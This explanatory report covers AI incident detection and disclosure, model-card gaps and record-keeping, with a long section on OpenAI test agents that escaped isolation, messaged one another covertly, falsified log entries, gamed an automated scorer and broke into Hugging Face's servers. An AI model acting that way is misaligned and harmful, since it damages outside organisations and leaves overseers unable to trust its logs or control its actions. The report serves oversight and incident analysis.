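The routing bug at first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share rose, peaking at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

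The bugs affected different models and platforms at different rates, so Anthropic's engineers received contradictory reports, and together the bugs looked like random variation. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with a traffic change that seemed ordinary. Anthropic could later date each bug from its change records, but it had no way to match incoming complaints to recent changes.

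An earlier workaround had hidden the bug in the compiler, the program that turns programmers' code into instructions for a chip. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its system occasionally dropped the most likely next word. The following August they corrected what they believed to be the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed the deeper compiler bug, which sometimes produced completely wrong results. The bug came and went depending on unrelated factors, including whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

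Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. To illustrate the effect, suppose 2% of answers are normally bad. If every misrouted request produced a bad answer, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the rate to about 2.8%. With the statistical test from the earlier baseline example, engineers would need to check about 2,200 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If only a quarter of the misrouted requests produced a bad answer, engineers would need to check about 33,000.

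Privacy rules also made diagnosis harder. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The limits protect users, but they kept engineers from examining many of the failures they needed to reproduce.

The routing bug ran for 30 days before engineers began releasing a fix. Most of that time passed before the company opened an investigation in late August. The compiler bug lasted at least eight days longer in Opus 3 than in Haiku 3.5 because engineers linked it to Opus 3 only after noticing further user reports.

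On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) that it had identified the causes. It published the full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the routing bug began. There it also stated that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand or server load, but customers have no records to check this against.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

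Seven months later Anthropic published a similar post-mortem about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes users' complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The systems that run the models were working normally. The faults lay in the software around them:

- On 4 March engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because the higher setting sometimes took so long that the screen appeared frozen. They reversed this on 7 April.
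- On 26 March they released a change that was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. They fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April they added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude's code worse. They removed it on 20 April.

Anthropic had documented the March change to the reasoning setting. In its tests, the change made results slightly worse but waits much shorter, and the company explained its reasons in a message in the product. Users still disliked the change. Anthropic knew the tradeoff but misjudged what its customers cared about, and better records would not necessarily have prevented that mistake.

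The bug in clearing old reasoning was a more typical hidden fault. It passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. Engineers also later ran an automated code reviewer on the faulty change. The reviewer found the bug when it used the newer Opus 4.7 model and had all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. That result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and the engineers already knew which change contained it.

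The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop in performance.

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of its live systems. In 2026 its tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. This does not show that Anthropic broke its promise, which concerned the systems that run the models, because those systems were fine in 2026. But a test that covers only the model will miss faults in the product around it. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

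### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had switched off the safeguards it applies to customers' versions so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public product, was also involved.

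The dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | Agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal service | |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet around this time |
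| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research network | Responders traced it to the security test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents knocked out the internal service | Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control, and took the service offline |
| 5–6 July | | Engineers rebuilt the service and blocked the known weaknesses |
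| 7 July | | Security tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems | Responders began to investigate |
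| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and informed Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI informed the public |

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using an improvised message board and moving around the internal network. Yet OpenAI states that on 5 and 6 July the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Those leaders could have ordered a longer halt.

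This helps explain why the July repairs fell short. Engineers treated the outage as a security problem in one service. They closed the weaknesses they had found and reported one of them to the supplier. This work was useful, but it did not change the agents' behaviour, and they reached the internet again within about a day of the restart. Anyone who had seen the May sighting, the June alert and the July outage together would have had good reason to ask why agents kept getting out, and to do so before letting the tests resume. If there had been a clear rule for raising warnings, someone might have seen the three together.

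Hindsight makes the warnings look more connected than they did at the time. They came from different training runs and tests, and OpenAI has no evidence linking some of the activity on 26 May to the July break-in. Judging the on-call staff fairly would also require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further, since an earlier response might still have failed to prevent it.

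The best opportunity to stop the agents was in the six weeks between the first sighting and the break-in. After 11 July there was little time to react, because the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access to several. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Unnamed sources cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said OpenAI noticed only after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

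OpenAI was also somewhat lucky to find out when it did. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) concluded in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's monitoring was inadequate because it had failed to alert the researchers running the test. The monitoring was also at risk because, The Next Web reports, the credentials the agents read inside OpenAI included those for the tool that raised the alert.

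The training logs contained more evidence. After the break-in, OpenAI used AI-assisted methods to review its models' written reasoning across millions of training and test runs. It found that agents had increasingly probed parts of the system outside their tasks during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI had previously monitored written reasoning mainly where staff used models for coding, and much less in research, so it made little use of this evidence until July.

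OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team to the activity more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate, made when it already knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had stopped the test, and on 27 June they had an alert and let the test continue.

### What outside investigators could check

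OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

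OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce them. Most of the agents' effort went into making those answers look legitimate to the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

This disagreement affects the choice of fix. Hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them. Removing impossible tasks might do more, because both investigations found that these tasks drove much of the behaviour. Every model that OpenAI tried had always failed at 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

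The investigators also found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained log entries that agents had falsified. Every example they found was an obvious, small-scale test, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs or different kinds of tampering. Either way, a runtime log is much weaker evidence if the system it records can change it.

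The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity.

The investigators had complete access to the agents' written reasoning but could not read it all. The message board contained about 1.2 million relevant entries, and many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for anyone to read in the time available. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing. They could only partly check its output, and it made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have spotted a lie.

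The assessment did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. Almost all the data came from 7 July or later, after the company had let the test continue and then restarted it. OpenAI's own account is therefore the only source for why the earlier warnings did not lead to a halt.

### How long companies took to find and report other incidents

The Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. They involved six runs in total, and the earliest took place in April, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a supplier's test environment had been set up wrongly, so the models could get online when they should not have been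 able to.

The April incident went unnoticed for about three months, but Anthropic found and published all three incidents within nine days of starting to look. Occasional spot checks would probably have missed them. Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, so staff would have had to read about 55,000 randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance of finding even one. A company has to search every log automatically to find something this rare.

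Nolan (2026) reports that in another incident, a group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier that year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the hijacking for weeks.

| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code faults | 4 March to 20 April | Began investigating in early March; traced the causes by 20 April | 23 April |
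| Claude's access to three organisations | Earliest in April | Late July, when it reviewed past runs | Public: 30 July |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before the public, according to unnamed employees | By 7 September, after a press report |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face: 20 July; public: 21 July |

A company can disclose a problem soon after discovering it and still be late, because the discovery itself took too long. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but Hugging Face had already dealt with the intrusion by then. In the wiki case, the delay apparently came after staff knew about the problem.

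Outside testers can also find incidents. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the incident was not caused by a failure of isolation.

The Hugging Face break-in and the incidents Anthropic found all arose in testing, and the earlier warning signs at OpenAI arose partly in training. None came from a product that customers were using, so they are poor evidence of how often customers' versions would behave this way. In OpenAI's own experiments, the tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. But the organisations whose systems the agents entered had not agreed to take part in any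 test. A system card for customers would not have warned them, particularly about a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

### Missing records and unused records

OpenAI and Anthropic missed faults in ChatGPT and Claude mainly because of gaps in their testing. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before releasing an update. Anthropic's tests were not sensitive enough in 2025 to detect a decline that users noticed, and in 2026 they did not cover enough of the product. Both companies knew what they had changed, so they could reverse it. The sycophancy problem was also partly due to an unheeded warning, because OpenAI released the update even though testers had noticed something odd.

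In the agent incidents, the records mostly existed. Anthropic had logs of all six runs but had not searched them for break-ins. In May, OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages, and in June they traced an alert to the same kind of activity, but the company still restarted the tests in July. These examples cannot show which problem is more common, because companies choose which of their faults to describe, and others become public only when a victim or a reporter reveals them.

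A company that lacks a measurement can add one, as OpenAI did when it made sycophancy tests part of its release process. More detailed logs would have been less help to the staff on call on 27 June, who already knew which test had caused the alert and that the agents were communicating. They judged that the test could continue.

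## What do today's model documents leave out?

When something went wrong, OpenAI and Anthropic could search their own logs and change records. Organisations that use these companies' models rely mainly on what the developers publish. Most published documents include test scores, and many describe the model's design. They contain much less about where the model fails, which uses the developer advises against and how the model's behaviour changes after an update.

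### Model cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face displays a card beside each model that developers share there. In 2024 Liang and colleagues analysed 32,000 of these cards. According to *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), they found that quality varied widely and that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

More recently, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, rated 100 Hugging Face model cards on 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture (its internal design), the measures its developer used to evaluate it and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation, and about 60% covered bias and out-of-scope uses (those the developer advises against). Cards that mentioned safety, bias or limitations rarely discussed them in depth.

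The cards also had no common layout. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. A buyer who wants to compare several models on one point may have to read each document in full.

*Model Cards Revisited* examined fewer cards more closely, checking ten against 43 requirements drawn mostly from AI ethics guidelines. All ten had information about the quality of the data or tests, but none explained how the developer would keep checking the model's accuracy after release, as the guidelines call for. The average card is probably no better, since five of the ten came from a group that earlier studies had praised and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face.

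It is hard to tell whether model cards have improved since Liang's study. There is better evidence that more cards exist than that they describe limitations more fully. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. Evaluation results also seem more common than they were. But these samples are much smaller than Liang's and were chosen differently. Many cards are also short. When *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) looked for detailed cards among 1,000 popular models, only 231 of the 926 cards in English had at least 1,000 words of description.

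### What the largest developers disclose

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that other products build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that make these models on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 89.4% of them, and the companies could then respond. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14.

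| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Terms of use | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Whether its safeguards work | 3 |
| How far the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |

Commercial developers often withhold the technical facts that most Hugging Face cards include. Six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, received no points for basic model information, such as size and architecture.

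The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall is not a reliable measure of how much transparency declined. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the criteria had changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. The index also covered some companies for the first time, and only seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much energy and computing power it used for training, but did not in 2025.

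Different scoring methods can also produce very different results. Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80%. Their method gives 45% of the score to safety evaluation and critical risks, whereas Wan and colleagues devote 34 of their 100 indicators to the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. Wan and colleagues assessed Grok 3, while the newer xAI model Mamirov and colleagues reviewed was Grok 4.1. Mamirov and colleagues also used different scorers. They had three language models vote on how complete each part of the documentation was, which cost less than $3 for 50 models. Neither method tests whether developers' statements are true.

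Mamirov and colleagues still found large gaps in safety documentation. Each of the 50 models could earn four points for documenting deceptive behaviour, and together they lost 148 of the 200 available. They also lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (invented facts) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

A low score on either scale doesn't necessarily mean a customer will struggle with a fault. The index by Wan and colleagues, for example, includes water use and the developer's organisation chart, which matter to the public but wouldn't help anyone work out why gas reports were going to the wrong queue.

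### What the gaps prevent an organisation from doing

For an organisation using a model, the most important gaps are those that stop it from noticing or investigating a fault. The table shows examples of these gaps for the housing association that uses a model to sort repair requests.

| Missing information | What the association cannot do |
|---|---|
| Uses and languages outside the tests | Know that a person should read requests in Polish |
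| Known failures | Recognise an odd label as an existing flaw, rather than search its own system for the cause |
| Rules for versions | Find out which version labelled a request, or whether the old one is still available |
| Accuracy checks after release | Know whether the supplier would notice a decline |
| Overlap between test and training data | Judge whether the test score will hold for its own tenants |

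All 13 companies in the index publish a change log, but at least six, including Amazon and Meta, do not publish a versioning protocol. A log can show that the developer changed a model on 3 March, but the association also needs to know whether its own requests went to the new version that day and how long it can keep using the old one. Without this information, it may know which date to investigate but be unable to roll back to the old version.

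Overlap between the training and test data matters because a model may do better on requests it has already seen. Suppose half of the test requests were also in the training data, and the model labelled all of those correctly. If it scored 98% overall, it would have scored 96% on the requests it had not seen. The association would then get twice as many wrong labels as it had planned for.

### Why a document about a model does not describe a system

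Even a complete model card covers only the model, the part of a product that Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare to an engine. The company that builds the product adds a prompt and often filters. It may also add tools, such as one for sending email, and retrieval, which looks up documents and passes them to the model.

A change to any of these can cause a fault while the model card remains accurate. If the housing association's retrieval software finds last year's repair policy, the model may correctly apply outdated rules. The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 were of this kind.

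A developer's system card covers only the developer's own product. A customer that builds a different product on the same model, with its own prompt, tools and filters, has to write its own documentation, and many companies publish little of it.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured gaps in the public information about 30 widely used AI agents, nearly all built on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, excluding facts about the underlying model. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with 227 of all 1,350 entries (17%). Only four agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

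The companies may have run tests that they did not disclose, because the researchers had only public information and what the companies told them. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but they gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Safety documentation matters more for agents than for chatbots in one respect, because an agent can act on its own mistake before anyone sees it.

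### What users of open-weight models lack

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The original developer usually cannot see how people use it or fix faults in downloaded copies, so the documents that come with the model matter more.

Chae and colleagues found that 75.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models had fields about safety in their model cards. Many of these fields gave general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests, the failures they revealed or the conditions that make the model less safe. A warning that applies to every language model gives users no reason to check one output more carefully than another. The researchers measured safety content mainly by keyword search, which cannot distinguish a disclaimer from a test result, so their figures may overstate how much useful information the cards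 contain.

Users also often cannot tell where a model's behaviour comes from. Developers may train a new model on an older model's outputs, or use the older model to judge the new one's answers, and the new model can inherit the older one's behaviour. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose these links in a standard way. If researchers later discover a flaw in the older model, users of the new one may not know that it could have the same flaw.

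The rules on permitted use are unclear too. Only 106 of the 500 cards referred to an acceptable use policy. Alibaba has one for its Qwen models, but the cards do not mention it, and the models' permissive licences leave little room for such restrictions. A company that read only the card and the licence could reasonably conclude that Alibaba allowed a use that its policy forbids.

### AI incidents in company filings

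A customer might look for a supplier's past failures in its reports to investors. In the US, listed companies file annual and quarterly reports, and separate reports on major events, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 307 incidents involving 21 listed companies from the AI Incident Database and searched each company's filings from the 12 months after the incident.

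| Closest disclosure in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 |
| Only general language about the same type of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. It matched both the technology and the harm in the incident in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of them in the rest. The incidents that companies did disclose tended to have large financial effects or formal legal consequences. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its self-driving car business.

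To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in the two lower rows and found no missed disclosures. Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) accounted for 238 of the 307 incidents, but even without the five companies that had the most incidents, 92.5% of the remaining incidents had no specific disclosure.

These figures do not show that the companies broke any rules. Companies generally must disclose what is important to investors, and most incidents in the database may be too small to affect a large company's value. The companies may also have explained some incidents on their websites, which the researchers did not search. But a customer cannot use the filings as a list of a supplier's known faults.

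*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of more than 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many of the statements were generic. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues examined more than 7,800 filings about AI on the form for reporting major events and found about two-thirds of them overwhelmingly positive.

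### Why the gaps persist

Developers have commercial and legal reasons to be selective about what they publish. Wan and colleagues note that good capability scores help sell a model, while published risks could help someone sue the company. Copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and companies that have invested heavily in computing power may want to keep the details from competitors. By contrast, all 13 companies publish terms of use, which can help them defend themselves in court.

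Documentation also costs money and takes time. According to Mamirov and colleagues, companies rushing to release a model often treat documentation as secondary, and the necessary facts are scattered among engineers, safety staff and communications teams. One company told Wan and colleagues that it was too busy to prepare a report for the index.

Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between how often people downloaded a model and how thoroughly its model card covered safety and related topics. This suggests that few users choose a model for its documentation, so customers may not reward developers for making it thorough. Some users may instead rely on the developer's reputation or run their own tests.

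Some of the missing information is public but hard to find. For six companies that did not submit reports, Wan and colleagues searched public documents both by hand and with an AI agent. For an average of 13 of the 100 indicators, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed. It missed information on eight others and returned some irrelevant material. A procurement officer with less time and expertise than the researchers will probably miss more than they did.

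IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. But IBM may have less to lose by doing so than the companies competing to build the most capable models. It estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. The three companies with the highest scores also all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy.

Some developers publish a great deal about safety. Mamirov and colleagues found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations of the five leading models they reviewed. It covered biological and cybersecurity risks, attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave, and sycophancy, which OpenAI had not tested for before it released an update in April 2025 that made its model flatter users. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 covered cyberattack exercises, risks from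 agents, and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly.

Much of this detail concerns severe misuse and the model's general conduct. A developer cannot test a general-purpose model on every task customers might give it, so it is unreasonable to expect OpenAI to know how well GPT-5 sorts gas reports in Polish. The company that builds the sorting service has to test that. But the developer can tell that company which languages its tests covered, which failures it already knows about and when the model changed.

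### Cards written by language models

If the effort of writing model cards is part of the problem, a language model could write them. Toma and colleagues built MCGenie, which drafts cards from files a developer already has, such as a research paper and configuration files. They tested it on 48 models that had detailed cards written by people. Of the generated cards, 26 (54%) were entirely correct, and the others typically had an inaccuracy in one section. The errors were mostly speculation or citations that did not match the text.

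The drafts resembled the originals least in sections that required judgement, such as "Caveats and Recommendations". Customers would look in these same sections for a model's weaknesses. The tool's results depended heavily on having a research paper to draw on, so it may do worse on ordinary models, and a small developer who has written neither a paper nor a card would probably get a poorer draft.

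Zhang and colleagues tested language models on a larger collection of 2,541 papers about models and datasets. They found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source, so a card with more fields filled in may also contain more unsupported statements. For someone investigating a fault, a false statement can be worse than a blank. A blank field prompts her to ask the developer, but an invented list of tested languages could lead her to rule out the real cause.

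Having several language models write the same model card and comparing the results is a weak safeguard. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models, the drafts agreed closely on ethical considerations, but mainly because the sources contained little about them. Having another model check the drafts against the sources and edit them helped more. On a five-point scale, one expert's average rating rose from 3.7 to about 4.4 after editing, and another's from 3.0 to about 3.7.

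Reorganising an existing model card is less risky than writing a new one. MCTidy, a second tool from Toma and colleagues, moves a card's text into a standard template, which would make it easier to compare models whose cards use different headings. In the typical card, it lost 4.5% of the pieces of information, or about three out of 69, and it rarely invented anything. A person should still compare the two versions, because one of the lost items could be the warning that the developer tested the model only in English.

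## Which records would stop small faults from growing?

An organisation that uses someone else's model cannot fill every gap in the developer's documents, but it can keep its own records. Five kinds are particularly useful because each shortens at least one delay between a fault and its repair.

| Record | Who writes it | What it speeds up | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of known failures | The developer, then whoever builds the service | Noticing wrong outputs | Users' attention |
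| A baseline and a fixed set of tests | Experienced staff choose the cases, engineers run them | Noticing a fault, ideally before release | Staff time, upkeep |
| Change records | Whoever makes the change | Finding the cause, returning to a working version | A few minutes per change, keeping old versions usable |
| Runtime logs | Software, automatically | Finding the cause, correcting affected cases | Privacy, security, storage |
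| An anomaly register | Anyone who notices something odd | Noticing a pattern, deciding to stop | Time to sort the reports |

### An update that loses the decimal point

Suppose a city benefits office receives 1,000 claims for emergency support each working day, 200 of them on paper. A program called the form reader turns each paper form into text. A language model then follows written instructions to label every claim "urgent" or "standard". Caseworkers review urgent claims within one working day and standard claims within 15. The model only sets the order of review, and caseworkers make every decision about money.

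On Monday 8 June the supplier installs a new version of the form reader. It reads handwriting better than the old one, but it drops the decimal point from sums of money. A woman who writes that she has £85.00 left appears in the system with £8,500. Thirty paper claims a day include pence, and the model now labels 12 of them "standard" when they should be urgent. The model works correctly with the number it receives.

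The fault affects 1.2% of claims. If nobody notices it, caseworkers will reach the first of these claims on 29 June. By then about 180 people will have joined the wrong queue, and some will have had almost no money for three weeks.

### Telling users where a model fails

A caseworker who knows where a system tends to go wrong can check those cases closely and spend less time on the rest. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this idea with 225 online workers. Each worker either spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, and some saw an AI's suggestions. Others saw the suggestions plus a short note whenever an item belonged to a group that the AI often got wrong. The note might give the AI's accuracy on that type of item as 20%.

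The AI was a mock-up whose errors the researchers controlled. It was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items each person saw, 40% of one group of five difficult items, and 20% of another group of five.

| Task | Accuracy with suggestions and notes, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Fake reviews | About 14 points higher (95% confidence interval 6 to 22) |
| Birds | About 8 points higher (0 to 16) |
| Satellite images | No significant difference |

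These figures combine the effect of the notes with the effect of the AI, but an office that already uses an AI needs to know what the notes add. Overall accuracy was not significantly higher with notes than with AI suggestions alone in any of the tasks. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The notes helped most with two similar woodpecker species. People who saw only the AI's suggestions did worse on these birds than people working without AI, and the notes removed that disadvantage. In the fake-review task, the notes did not improve accuracy on the difficult items. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people could not tell whether to overrule the AI even when they knew its suggestion was probably wrong.

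*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar limit. Participants who saw a model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion in 61% of the cases where it was wrong. Those who rejected the wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time. A useful note therefore has to state what the user should do. For example, "Compare the amount with the scan" would help a caseworker more than an accuracy figure for paper forms.

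Later experiments with related aids have had mixed results. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) had users look for an AI's weaknesses themselves, in an exercise modelled on debugging, but this did not make them better at judging when to rely on it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who received separate advice for each type of input, along with explanations, relied on the AI appropriately in 66.9% of trials, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only its overall advice. The AI was right in 75% of trials, so participants could have raised their score just by agreeing with it more often. Neither experiment repeated the one by Cabrera and colleagues, whose participants were also not experts and had little at stake.

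A note is quick to write once somebody has found the failure, but each one takes up users' attention. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping notes short and writing them only for common or serious failures, because people start to ignore warnings that appear constantly. In the benefits office, a note on paper claims that show more than £1,000 might appear a few dozen times a day. A note on every claim would appear 1,000 times a day, and caseworkers would soon stop reading it.

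Fixing the form reader would be better than warning people about it, but a repair can take time and may cause new faults. Until a repair is ready, a note about the fault gives users some protection. On 8 June, however, nobody in the benefits office could have written one, because nobody knew about the missing decimal point.

### A baseline and a fixed set of tests

Engineers use a regression test to check whether a new version of a model still gets right what the old one got right. They run both versions on the same set of cases, for which experienced staff have agreed on the answers in advance, so they can compare the results case by case. This can reveal a fault that the total score hides.

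Suppose the benefits office had picked 400 past claims at random, and the old version labelled 16 of them wrongly. The new form reader would probably cause about five new errors. If it also corrected three old ones by reading handwriting better, the total would rise from 16 to 18, and accuracy would fall from 96% to 95.5%. Most managers would accept that drop, but a list of the five claims that went from right to wrong would show that all were on paper and had an amount 100 times too large.

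In the example, the office tested the update on claims submitted online because they were easier to collect. The form reader doesn't process online claims, so no labels changed and the update passed. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar gaps in their tests.

Building the test set would take about 67 hours of staff time if two caseworkers each spent five minutes on each of 400 claims. The office would also have to add cases when the form or the rules changed, and withhold some cases from the supplier, who might otherwise adjust the system until it passed the tests without getting better at handling real claims. Running the tests afterwards takes little effort, although a model that gives varying answers needs several runs per case.

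A baseline can reveal faults that the tests miss. It makes a later rise in the error rate easier to confirm, and it lets staff monitor the number of urgent labels without checking whether each one is right. The office normally labels 250 claims a day urgent. The fault reduces this to 238, which is hard to notice because the daily total typically varies by about 14 by chance. But among paper claims, the office would expect 320 urgent labels in four days and see only 272. A drop that large would happen by chance less than once in 3,000 four-day periods.

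Setting an automatic alarm for every group the office can think of, such as each language, district and type of form, would produce too many false alarms. An alarm set at three standard deviations below normal goes off by chance about once in 740 checks. With 50 groups and one check a day, staff would get a false alarm roughly every 15 working days. That is tolerable, but 1,000 groups would produce more than one a day. The office should therefore choose the groups in which a missed fault would do the most harm, or in which a recent change makes a fault more likely.

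### Change records that cover the whole system

Many organisations record new versions of a model but not changes to the parts around it, even though those parts can cause an incident on their own. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt, so a record of model versions alone would not have shown the change.

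Ezell and colleagues recommend that each new version have a record of the training data, feedback and training methods behind it. The record should also cover changes to the other components, including the code that connects the model to its instructions and tools. The benefits office cannot record how the supplier trained the model, but it can record what it installed. Its entry for 8 June might look like this:

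| Field | Change record CH-118 |
|---|---|
| Live from | 8 June 2026, 06:00 |
| Changed | Form reader, version 4.1 to 4.2 |
| Unchanged | Triage model 3.0, instructions version 12, model settings, claims database |
| Reason | Better reading of handwriting |
| Made by / approved by | Supplier / claims systems manager |
| Tests | 400 past claims, all submitted online; no labels changed |
| Return to | Form reader 4.1, available until 8 September; takes 20 minutes |
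| Who uses the output | Caseworkers; budget team (weekly count of urgent claims) |

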